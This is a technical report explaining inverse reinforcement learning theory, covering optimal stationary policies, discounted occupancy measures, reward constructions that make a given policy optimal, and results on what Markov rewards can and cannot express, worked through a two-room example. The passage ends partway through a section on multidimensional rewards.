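# Why any observed behaviour can be explained by a stationary reward: optimal-policy and maximum-entropy results in inverse reinforcement learning

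## Decision processes, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some fixed reward function, and usually under infinitely many, so behaviour alone does not identify the reward. The field has faced this problem from the start. How far the problem extends, and what an observer can do about it, depends on definitions from the theory of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions.

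### States, actions and rewards

At each step of a Markov decision process, an agent in some state s picks an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state s' with transition probability P(s'|s,a).

Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, define a state as all the information that, together with the action, determines the reward and the probabilities of what comes next. The modeller has to choose states that meet this definition. For example, if a machine breaks down more often the longer it has run, the state must include how many hours it has run as well as the fact that it is running.

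The reward function r is a fixed rule that gives a number for each state, or for each state and action. It is stationary if the rule does not change with time. Some authors also let the reward depend on the next state. In a fixed environment this adds nothing, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out, because one can replace the reward by its average over next states,

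r(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) · r(s,a,s'), summed over s',

and every policy still earns the same expected total. (The averages do move if the transition probabilities move.)

The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now has a discounted value of about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In this report, "environment" means everything except the reward, which includes the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

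The running example is an environment with two rooms, Left and Right, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying keeps the agent in its room, and switching moves it to the other one. Both actions are deterministic. The discount factor is 0.9. So far neither room has a reward.

### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind, a history-dependent policy, can use every state the agent has visited and every action it has taken. An example for the two rooms is "switch if you have just stayed twice in a row, otherwise stay". A Markovian policy uses only the current state and the time step, as in "stay on even-numbered steps, switch on odd ones". A stationary policy uses only the current state, so the agent takes the same action, or chooses among actions with the same probabilities, each time it is in a given room.

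A stationary policy is deterministic if it assigns a single action to each state. The two-room world has four deterministic policies, since there are two choices in each of two rooms. A world with twenty states and two actions in each has more than a million. Here, a random policy means a stationary policy that gives every action some positive probability in every state. Tossing a fair coin in both rooms is an example.

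In a Markov decision process, the Markov property describes the environment and does not restrict the agent. Puterman and Chan stress that under a history-dependent policy the sequence of states need not be a Markov chain, because the next state can depend on the distant past through the agent's memory. Anyone who starts from observed behaviour therefore cannot assume, from the model alone, that the agent ignores the past.

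### Values and the Bellman equation

The value function of a policy π gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted sum of rewards from there onward:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

For a stationary policy, the infinite sum can be written as a recursion. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over the policy's actions and the environment's transitions.

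Suppose the reward is 1 for every step that begins in Right and 0 for every step that begins in Left, whichever action the agent takes. Take the policy "switch in Left, stay in Right". An agent in Right collects 1 and is in Right again, so

V(Right) = 1 + 0.9 · V(Right), which gives V(Right) = 10.

An agent in Left collects nothing and moves to Right, so

V(Left) = 0 + 0.9 · V(Right) = 9.

The coin-tossing policy takes one more line. Let m be the average of the two values. Wherever the agent starts, its next room is Left or Right with equal chance, so V(Left) = 0.9m and V(Right) = 1 + 0.9m. Averaging the two gives m = 0.5 + 0.9m, so m = 5, and the values are 4.5 and 5.5. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

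| Policy | Value from Left | Value from Right |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in Left, stay in Right | 9 | 10 |
| Stay in both rooms | 0 | 10 |
| Switch in both rooms | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Stay in Left, switch in Right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin in both rooms | 4.5 | 5.5 |

An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as any other's in every state. Among the policies in the table, "Switch in Left, stay in Right" meets this definition. "Stay in both rooms" matches it from Right but has a much lower value from Left. Grand-Clément distinguishes a policy that is optimal from one starting state, which can still choose badly in states it never reaches, from a "uniformly optimal" policy, which is optimal from every state. From here on, "optimal" means uniformly optimal. An observer cannot always tell whether a policy is optimal in this stronger sense. An agent that begins in Right and never leaves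 behaves identically under the first two policies in the table, so watching it cannot reveal what it would have done in Left.

The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same discounted sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s'|s,a) · V^π(s').

For the best policy in the table, staying in Left has action value 0 + 0.9 · 9 = 8.1, against 9 for switching. In Right, staying has 10 and switching has 1 + 0.9 · 9 = 9.1. In each room the policy already takes the action with the higher number, so no single departure from it pays. The Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, turns this into a condition on the optimal value function V⋆:

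V⋆(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s'|s,a) · V⋆(s') ], for every state s.

The numbers 9 and 10 satisfy it, since 9 is the larger of 8.1 and 9, and 10 is the larger of 10 and 9.1.

The discount factor γ appears in this equation alongside the reward, and changing it alone can change the best action. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* gives an example in which an agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 5 at every step forever. The alternative gives a reward of 10 now and 10 at the next step, followed by a 10% chance of returning to the start and a 90% chance of entering a state with a reward of −100 at every step from then on. A patient agent chooses the safe action. Setting the two actions' values equal shows that an agent with γ below about 0.22 chooses the risky one. An observer who assumed the wrong discount factor could easily mistake this agent's impatience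 for indifference to the −100 state.

### The existence theorem

In the two-room table, one policy was best from both rooms. It is not obvious that this always happens. Different policies might be best from Left and Right, or the best behaviour might require memory or randomness.

None of this can happen in a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions. Such a problem always has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy, which does at least as well from every state as any other policy, including those with unlimited memory (Theorem 6.2.10 in Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*, 1994). *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that keeps Puterman's numbering. This version also allows a countably infinite set of states, provided each state has finitely many actions and the rewards are bounded.

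*Markov Decision Problems* credits the theorem to a 1965 paper by the statistician David Blackwell. Ronald Howard had already introduced policy iteration in 1960. This algorithm computes the value of a deterministic policy, switches to the actions that look best under that value, and repeats until nothing changes.

The chapter also gives an informal argument for this. Suppose an optimal policy acts differently after two histories that end in the same state. The environment's response from that state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it, so the continuation that earns more reward is available after both histories. The agent therefore loses nothing by using that continuation in both cases. Making this replacement for all histories gives an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

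The full proof treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as an operator T, called the Bellman operator. Replacing V⋆ on that side with any assignment v of numbers to states gives a new assignment Tv. If two assignments u and v differ by at most d in any state, then for a given action their averages over next states also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces this bound to γd. Taking the best action cannot widen the gap, because if corresponding entries of two lists differ by at most γd, so do the lists' maxima. So Tu and Tv differ by at most γd in any state, which means that T is a contraction.

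Such a contraction has exactly one fixed point, an assignment that T leaves unchanged. If there were two, a distance d apart, applying T would give d ≤ γd, so d = 0 and they would be the same point. A fixed point exists because repeatedly applying T converges to it from any starting point. In the two-room world, starting from zero for both rooms, the values for (Left, Right) are (0, 1), then (0.9, 1.9), then (1.71, 2.71), and so on towards (9, 10). After k rounds the error in both rooms is exactly 10 · 0.9^k, so it takes 44 rounds to get within 0.1.

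A policy that is greedy with respect to this fixed point V⋆ takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. V⋆ therefore satisfies the recursion for the greedy policy's value. That recursion is also a contraction and has only one solution, so the greedy policy's value is V⋆.

It remains to show that no policy, with or without memory, does better. Grand-Clément considers an agent that follows an arbitrary policy for one step and then receives V⋆ of the state it has reached. Starting from s, its expected return is at most V⋆(s), because V⋆(s) is the maximum over actions and a mixture of actions cannot do better than the best one. The same bound holds over n steps, where the agent collects n discounted rewards plus γ^n times V⋆ of the final state. As n grows, the final term shrinks to zero, so the policy's own value is also at most V⋆(s). RL Theory's *The Fundamental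 Theorem* instead replaces the policy with memory by a stationary one of equal value. An earlier computer-checked proof, *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), builds on Puterman's argument but doesn't need this step because it assumes stationary policies throughout. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz do compare against policies with memory.

The proof also shows that a stationary policy is optimal exactly when it puts probability only on greedy actions. An optimal agent may therefore randomise, but only among actions that tie exactly for best. For this reason, Grand-Clément warns against speaking of "the" optimal policy. In the two-room world with a reward for Right, there are no ties, so the stationary optimal policy is unique. If the reward is 0 everywhere, all actions tie and every policy is optimal, including the coin-tosser's and the history-dependent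 ones.

### From behaviour back to reward

The existence theorem states that, for any reward in a given environment, at least one stationary deterministic policy is optimal. In the inverse problem, an observer knows the policy and wants to find the reward. The theorem does not settle whether every policy is optimal for some reward, or whether that reward is unique.

Counting the possibilities already makes the second look hopeless. In the two-room world, a reward on rooms and actions consists of four real numbers, but there are only four deterministic policies. The iteration above also showed that different values can lead to the same policy. After one round the values were (0, 1), far from (9, 10), yet an agent greedy with respect to them would already have switched in Left and stayed in Right. The values kept climbing for dozens of rounds without changing what the agent should do.

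Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost can be recovered from a control law that is optimal for it in a linear system. Economists studied related problems in the 1970s. Keeney and Raiffa treated choices with immediate outcomes, and Thomas Sargent treated a dynamic case, using observations of labour demand over time. Stuart Russell posed the problem for learning agents in 1998 and recognised that it is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine the answer. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell described the set of rewards that fit a given deterministic policy.

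Cao and colleagues separate two difficulties. The first is statistical, since the observer has to estimate the policy from finitely many actions. More data resolves this, as long as the agent keeps returning to every state. The second, which makes the problem ill-posed, remains even when the observer knows the environment and the policy perfectly.

The claim that any behaviour can be explained by some reward therefore concerns the first of the observer's questions, and it is neither true nor false until we specify three things.

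Whether some reward makes a policy the only optimal one depends partly on whether the reward may depend on the action. For the agent that stays put in both rooms, a reward that depends only on the room cannot do this, because staying in Left is strictly better than switching only if Left has the higher reward, and staying in Right is strictly better only if Right does. If the reward may also depend on the action, a bonus for staying makes this policy the only optimal one.

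The behaviour model is the assumed rule by which an agent with a given reward chooses its policy. Under strict optimality, a reward explains the coin-tosser only if it makes staying and switching tie exactly in both rooms, so adding a thousandth to the reward for one of the actions makes the explanation fail. Cao and colleagues note that as the reward varies, an optimal agent's choice stays the same and then changes abruptly, rather than varying smoothly. An agent that also values the randomness, or entropy, of its own choices responds smoothly, and a coin toss can be its only best response to a reward.

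The last is whether the behaviour is stationary. Suppose an agent stays for two steps in each room, then switches, and repeats this for ever. In Left it sometimes stays and sometimes switches, so no deterministic policy on the two rooms describes it. A stationary reward on rooms and actions can make it optimal only if both actions tie in both rooms, and then every other policy is optimal too. The agent's routine is regular, and looks erratic only to an observer who records the room but not how long the agent has been there. Whether the behaviour has a better explanation therefore depends on what the observer counts as a state.

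## Reducing observed behaviour to a stationary policy

Results about fitting rewards assume a known policy, but an observer has only a record of the states an agent was in and the actions it took. If the agent's choices depend only on the current state, the observer can recover the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. If they also depend on the past, no stationary policy describes the agent fully, but there is always one that earns the same expected return as the agent under every stationary reward.

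### Counting actions

The natural estimate of π(a|s) is the share of visits to s on which the agent took action a:

estimate of π(a|s) = (steps in s with action a) / (steps in s).

Suppose that in a record of the two-room world, the agent switched on 10 of its 40 steps in Left. The estimated probability of switching in Left is then 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.07. According to Cao and colleagues, such estimates converge to the true policy with probability one if the agent follows a stationary policy and every state keeps recurring as the record grows.

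The observer can also find the transition probabilities by counting the share of times that action a in state s led to s'. This requires every state-action pair to recur, which is a stronger condition. A random policy meets it as long as some sequence of actions leads, with positive probability, from any state to any other. A deterministic agent takes only one action in each state, so its observer has to learn what the other actions do from another source, such as a floor plan of the two rooms. Without that knowledge, the observer cannot judge whether the agent's actions are optimal.

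### States the agent never visits

For the agent that starts in Right and never leaves, the counting formula gives 0/0 in Left, so the record does not determine the policy there.

The same gap leaves the reward undetermined. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for staying in Right, 0 for switching from either room, and an unknown amount x for staying in Left. Staying in Right forever has a value of 10, and moving to Left and staying there has a value of 0.9 · 10x, so staying in Right is optimal from Right as long as x is at most about 1.11. Rewards of −1,000 and 1 for staying in Left therefore both fit the record, but they imply different behaviour in Left. The agent would switch back if x were below 0.9 and stay if x were above 0.9.

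*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) counts a reward as fitting if the expert's policy maximises expected return under it. Knowing that a reward fits in this sense does not determine the best action in states that the expert's policy never reaches. The ceiling of 1.11 exists only because the agent could have gone to Left and did not. If no action could reach a third room from Right, the record would put no limit on that room's reward.

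### Discounted visit frequencies

The counting formula can be applied to any record, including one left by an agent with memory. Such agents are common, and *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) mentions ensembles of policies and policies that change while the agent learns. An observer can check for memory by grouping visits to a state by what came before, such as the previous action. For a stationary agent, the action frequencies match across groups, apart from sampling error. If they clearly differ, the agent's choice depends on the past or on something in the present that the observer did not record.

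What a stationary policy can preserve in such a case is the agent's discounted visit frequencies,

d(s,a) = Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The literature calls d an occupancy or occupation measure. Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the two-room world, though some papers rescale them to add up to 1. Discounting can be replaced by a process that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, a standard transformation also used in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2019). Then d(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before the process stops.

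A stationary reward is the same each time a given state-action pair occurs, so a policy's expected return is the sum of r(s,a) · d(s,a) over all pairs, where d(s,a) is the pair's visit frequency under that policy. Two policies with the same visit frequencies therefore have the same expected return under every stationary reward, as Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum point out in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*.

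The equivalence theorem states that for any policy and any starting distribution, the stationary policy

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ d(s,a'), summed over all actions a' in the denominator,

has the same discounted visit frequencies as the original. In states that the agent never visits, the denominator is zero and π can be anything.

To see why this works, write d(s) for the denominator, the total frequency of state s, and μ(s) for the probability of starting there. An agent is in a state either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere one step earlier, so

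d(s') = μ(s') + γ · Σ P(s'|s,a) · d(s,a), summed over s and a.

This holds even for an agent with memory, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Substituting d(s,a) = π(a|s) · d(s) gives linear equations for the state frequencies alone. The state frequencies of the stationary policy π satisfy the same equations. These have only one solution because, as with the Bellman equation, the gap between any two solutions would have to equal a discounted, and therefore smaller, version of itself. The observed behaviour and π therefore have the same state frequencies, and multiplying these by π(a|s) gives the same state-action frequencies.

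For the agent that starts in Left and switches rooms after every two stays, the two stays and the switch in each room have weights in the ratio 1 : 0.9 : 0.81. The matching stationary policy therefore switches with probability 0.81/2.71, or about 0.30, in both rooms. Plain counting would give one third, because every third action is a switch. For a stationary agent, the two methods converge to the same answer. For an agent with memory, the observer has to weight each step by γ^t, where t is counted from the start of the run. At γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps account for 99% of the weight, so if the agent or the environment is random, the observer needs many runs and gains little from making each run longer.

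The stationary policy that matches the behaviour also depends on where the agent starts, as RL Theory stresses. For example, an agent might always stay if it started in Left and always switch if it started in Right. A stationary policy would have to stay in Left to match the first case and switch in Left to match the second, so no single stationary policy matches both.

### Where the theorem comes from

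Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved a version in which the replacement policy can change with time. In state s at time t, the replacement policy takes each action with the probability that the original agent takes that action when it is in s at time t. They showed by induction that every state-action pair then has the same probability at every step under the replacement policy as under the original agent's behaviour. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, cite the result as Theorem 5.5.1 of Puterman's textbook.

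Discounting also makes it possible to remove the dependence on time. Borkar proved this in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes* (1988), and Feinberg and Piunovskiy credit Borkar with the discovery. In 2008, Denardo and colleagues called the result well known and referred readers to Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

Derman and Strauch note that stationary policies can fail to match long-run averages, where all steps count equally. In the two-room example, suppose an agent starts in Left and tosses a coin once. On heads it stays in Left forever, and on tails it moves to Right and stays there forever. At γ = 0.9, the stationary policy that matches the agent's discounted frequencies leaves Left with probability 1/11 at each step and always stays in Right. This policy is certain to end up in Right, whereas the original agent has an even chance of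 remaining in Left.

### Strict alternation

The loss is easiest to see with a single state and two actions, A and B, which the agent takes in strict alternation, starting with A. At γ = 0.9,

d(A) = 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26,

d(B) = 0.9 · d(A) = 4.74.

The matching stationary policy takes A with probability 5.26/10, or about 0.526. This is slightly above one half only because A came first, and an agent that started with B would have the opposite bias. The size of the bias depends on the discount factor, so at γ = 0.5 the policy would take A with probability 0.667.

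The coin-tosser repeats its previous action about half the time, while the alternating agent never does. The coin-tosser has about a one in a thousand chance of producing ten steps of the observed sequence. A third agent could choose once at the start, with probability 0.526 for A, then repeat that choice forever and still have frequencies of 5.26 and 4.74. A reward that depends only on the action gives all three agents the same expected return, so no such reward can explain the alternation.

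The equivalence covers expected sums of rewards, but an agent may have a different kind of objective. Mutti and colleagues describe an agent that starts between two larger rooms, with just enough steps to visit every state. An agent with memory can explore one room and then the other on every run, while a memoryless one has to choose at random when it returns to the middle, so it sometimes explores the same room twice. Both agents cover the rooms evenly when averaged over many runs, but the memoryless one doesn't do so within each run. Mutti and colleagues prove that, when the goal is even coverage within each run, memoryless policies are suboptimal in general, so no reward that adds up over visits can express this goal. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies single-run objectives in the discounted, infinite-horizon case and converts the problem into an equivalent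 "occupancy MDP".

### Adding memory to the state

An observer who wants to keep the alternation can enlarge the state to include whether the current step, counting from zero, is even or odd. Every action switches the state between "even" and "odd", and the observed policy is "A on even steps, B on odd steps". This policy is stationary and deterministic, and the observer can recover it from a short record by counting the actions taken in each state.

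The same method works for any memory that the observer can update from its old value and the latest step. The agent that stays twice and then switches needs a three-valued counter in each room, so two states become six. Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria* describes a general condition on information about the past under which policies that use it become stationary policies of a transformed model. At the extreme, Mutti and colleagues define a decision process whose states are entire histories, so any policy is stationary in it.

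The estimate fails, however, if the state includes too much memory. In the one-state world there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps, and a single run passes through each at most once, so every probability estimated from that run is 0 or 1. An agent that chose actions by tossing a fair coin would look as deterministic as the alternating agent, and the condition that every state keeps recurring would fail.

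The choice of memory also affects what the policy predicts in situations the record does not cover. The state could contain the previous action instead of the step number, with the policy "do whatever you did not do last time". Both descriptions fit the alternation, but they differ if something forces the agent to take A twice in a row. An agent that follows the step number then takes A again, because the next step is even, while an agent that remembers its last action takes B. Unless the record contains such a disturbance, the observer cannot tell which description is right.

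If the state includes memory, the reward can depend on the agent's history. Suppose the reward is 1 for A on even steps and for B on odd steps, and 0 otherwise. Alternation is then the only optimal policy, with a return of 10, compared with about 5 for the matching coin toss. But this reward is not stationary on the original single state, because the same action gets 1 at some times and 0 at others. A reward that depends only on whether the action is A or B still cannot distinguish alternation from the coin toss, whatever memory the state contains.

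### Why a policy with memory is never the only optimal one

For any reward on the original states and actions, the existence theorem guarantees a stationary optimal policy, so a policy that uses memory can at best match it. Denardo and colleagues describe the geometry behind these ties. For a fixed starting distribution, the achievable visit frequencies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the frequencies produced by deterministic stationary policies. Expected return is linear in the frequencies, so at least one corner always maximises it. A policy whose frequencies lie between corners can be optimal only if those corners are optimal.

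In the one-state example, the polytope is the line segment from (10, 0), for always taking A, to (0, 10), for always taking B. Alternation gives the point (5.26, 4.74) on this segment and earns 5.26 · r(A) + 4.74 · r(B). The highest possible return is 10 times the larger reward. Alternation earns this only if r(A) = r(B), in which case every policy is optimal. A policy with memory can also have the frequencies of a corner, but only if it takes the same action on every visit to a given state, so its memory doesn't affect its behaviour.

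An agent that also values the entropy of its choices strictly prefers the matching coin toss to strict alternation under any stationary reward on A and B. Both earn the same reward, but if the weight λ on entropy is 1, the coin toss also collects a discounted bonus of about 6.9. Alternation collects no bonus because the agent's past completely determines each action. If an observer replaces the alternation with its matching policy and then fits a reward assuming that the agent values entropy, the fitted reward explains the coin toss rather than the agent's actual behaviour.

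## Writing a reward that makes a given policy optimal

Given a deterministic policy on some set of states, an observer can write a one-line stationary reward that makes the policy optimal. Two constructions work in every environment.

### A constant reward

A reward of c for every action, including c = 0, gives every policy the same value, c/(1 − γ). The observed policy is then optimal, but so is every other policy, so a constant reward gives the observer no reason to expect one action over another. A stronger requirement is that the observed policy be the only optimal one.

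### A reward for the observed action

This stronger requirement is also easy to meet. For a deterministic policy π, let

r(s,a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

No policy can collect more than 1 per step, so no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that follows π collects 1 at every step from every starting state, so it reaches this maximum and π is optimal. Each time an agent departs from π, it collects 0 instead of 1, which lowers its discounted return by γ^t if the departure happens t steps after the start. Any policy that has some chance of departing from π falls short of the maximum, even if it uses memory, so π is the only optimal policy.

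In the two-room world, the policy "switch in Left, stay in Right" is optimal under a reward of 1 for each action it chooses and 0 for the other two actions. Following the policy is worth 10 from either room. In each room, the policy's action has a value of 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10, and the other action has a value of 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9. The policy's values therefore satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives as the test of whether a deterministic policy is optimal.

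The table compares the best achievable action values under three rewards:

| Reward | Stay in Left | Switch in Left | Stay in Right | Switch in Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every action | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 for the observed action | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 for being in Right | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |

The last two rewards have the same unique optimal policy. They also rank all other policies in the same order from any given starting room, because a departure loses the same amount in both rooms (1 under one reward, 0.9 under the other). *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats a reward function as notation whose meaning is the preferences it produces over policies. By that standard, these two rewards express the same goal, at least while the environment stays fixed.

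*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a version that also covers policies that randomise. The reward is 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for every action it never takes. This makes the policy optimal, along with every other policy that takes only those actions. If the policy sometimes takes every available action, as a coin-tosser does, the reward is 0 everywhere. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no stationary reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Singling out a random policy requires a different model of behaviour.

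### Why the construction reveals nothing about the agent

The construction assumes that the reward may depend on the action. If the reward depends only on the state, some policies can never be the only optimal policy, such as that of the agent that stays put in both rooms.

Constructing this reward also requires the whole policy. To write it down for twenty states, the observer has to list twenty actions, and that list is already the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise by measuring an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that prints it. One short program turns any policy into the reward for its actions, and another recovers the policy by picking the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. The shortest programs for the policy and the reward therefore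 have nearly the same length, however complicated the policy is. Armstrong and Mindermann use this result to argue against relying on simplicity to find an agent's true reward.

The second program also shows that an agent with this reward never needs to plan more than one step ahead. The proof of optimality did not use the transition probabilities, so the same reward would make π optimal even if switching kept the agent in its room and staying moved it. The reward does not depend on where the agent's actions lead, so the observer cannot learn from it what the agent was trying to reach.

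The construction therefore shows only that a suitable reward exists. It would work equally well if the agent's action in each state had been chosen at random. Suppose the builders add a third room with a door to Right. If the agent's reward is 1 for being in Right and 0 elsewhere, an observer can predict that an agent in the third room will go through the door. If the reward is a list of observed actions, it has no entry for the third room until someone has watched the agent there. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer learning a reward to copying a policy because a reward is usually shorter and carries over better to new environments. A reward that merely lists the policy is no shorter than the policy and carries over no better.

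Skalse and Abate therefore call the problem "rather trivial" when the task is a single deterministic policy. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They argue that if a policy defines the goal, an intelligent agent only has to carry out that policy or rewrite it in another form.

### Two optimal policies can force others to be optimal

An observer may have more than one policy to explain. Suppose the agent stays in both rooms on some runs and switches in both rooms on all the others. A reward would explain this pattern if it made these the only two optimal policies, but no stationary reward on rooms and actions can do this.

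To prove this, suppose both policies are optimal. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest action value. Since "stay in both rooms" and "switch in both rooms" are both optimal, staying and switching are both best actions in Left and in Right. The policies "switch in Left, stay in Right" and "stay in Left, switch in Right" are therefore optimal too. Optimality is decided one state at a time, so, as *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) notes, any optimal action in one state can be combined with any optimal action in each of the others to form an optimal policy.

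Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it consists of all policies that take only allowed actions, for some fixed choice of at least one allowed action in each state. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, for any reward, the allowed actions in each state are those with the highest action value.

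In the two-room world, a list can allow staying, switching or both in each room, which gives nine possible lists. The four deterministic policies form fifteen non-empty sets, so six of these sets do not correspond to any list: the two pairs whose policies differ in both rooms and the four sets of three policies.

The same obstacle appears in larger environments. In a blog post about their work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a reward that depends only on its position and action cannot reflect that direction.

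### What stationary rewards cannot express

The formal study behind that example is by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider a designer who wants to convey a task to a learning agent through a stationary reward, and they define a task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies divides the deterministic policies into good and bad ones.
- A policy order ranks some or all deterministic policies, possibly with ties.
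- A trajectory order ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

A reward expresses one of these tasks if the values or returns it produces match the division or ranking. Abel and colleagues measure values and returns from a fixed starting state, and note that an extra starting state can represent a random start. They use two standards for sets of policies. The strict one requires all acceptable policies to be optimal and all others to be worse, while the looser one requires only that every acceptable policy be better than every unacceptable one.

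More sets of acceptable policies can meet the looser standard. Suppose the agent starts in either room of the two-room world with equal probability, and every policy is acceptable except "switch in both rooms". No reward meets the strict standard. Since the agent can start in either room, an optimal policy has to be optimal from both, and if the three acceptable policies are all optimal, the fourth must be too. But a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for switching meets the looser standard. Averaged over the two starts, the three acceptable policies have values of 10, 9.5 and 9.5, and "switch in both rooms" has a value of 0.

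Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three definitions includes tasks that no stationary reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. To prove the result for trajectories, suppose the agent acts once in state 1 and then once in state 2, so the good trajectories are "first action, then second" and "second action, then first". Together, the two good trajectories include each of the four possible rewards once, with the rewards from state 2 discounted, and so do the two bad trajectories. The two totals are equal for any discount factor, so the good trajectories cannot both have higher returns than the bad ones.

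In a second example, the agent starts in Right. It never reaches Left under either "stay in both rooms" or "switch in Left, stay in Right", so the two policies produce the same behaviour and no reward can give them different values from that start. If policies are compared only by their value from the start state, even a single policy can be inexpressible. The reward for the observed action avoids this problem only because "optimal" here means optimal from every state.

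Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as a complete ranking of policies. In a complex environment a learner rarely finds an optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They show that a single stationary reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of them. With two rewards, for example, a ranking of policies by the lower of their two totals generally cannot be reduced to one reward.

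### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists and otherwise report that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm has three steps:

1. It lists every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. It computes the discounted visit frequencies of the acceptable policies and of these neighbours.
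3. It searches for a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same return and every neighbour a return lower by at least ε, making ε as large as possible.

Returns are linear in the reward, so the last step is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. If the largest possible ε is 0, no reward works.

Checking only the neighbours is enough because a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, can turn any policy into an optimal one. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy and ends at an acceptable one has to pass through a neighbour. With twenty states and two actions, a single acceptable policy has twenty neighbours, out of more than a million policies.

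The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem if rewards can take any real value. Abel and colleagues show that a version of the problem for policy orders is NP-hard when rewards must come from a fixed, finite list, so no polynomial-time method exists for it unless P equals NP. This difficulty doesn't arise for a single policy, because the reward values 0 and 1 are always enough to make it optimal.

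They also give a task that some reward can express in each of two environments, but that no single reward can express in both. The action that keeps the agent in place in one environment moves it in the other. Their proof covers only rewards on states. For this task, a reward on actions would work in both environments, because it can reward the required actions directly.

Abel and colleagues tested the algorithm for sets of policies in two experiments. The first used small environments, by default with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward could express. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward could express. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger and, most noticeably, as the policies within a set became less alike.

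Skalse and Abate's condition helps to explain this pattern. For two policies to be the only optimal ones, they must differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, each policy differs from 8 of the 80 others in exactly one state. If every policy visits every state, a randomly chosen pair therefore has a one in ten chance of being expressible under the strict standard.

The second experiment used a textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies, which rely on slips to get past the fire. Abel and colleagues trained an agent with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values by trial and error, for 250 episodes of ten steps and repeated this 50 times. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the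 fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues expected the fast learning because the set of policies already contained so much knowledge. The experiment shows that a designer can use a reward to teach an agent a policy the designer already has, which is different from discovering what an agent wants.

### Several rewards with minimum totals

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks what changes if the designer can use several rewards at once. Each reward has a minimum total, and a policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum. Miura states the conditions in terms of discounted visit frequencies:

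- One reward with one minimum is enough if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable policies' frequencies equals a weighted average of the unacceptable policies' frequencies.
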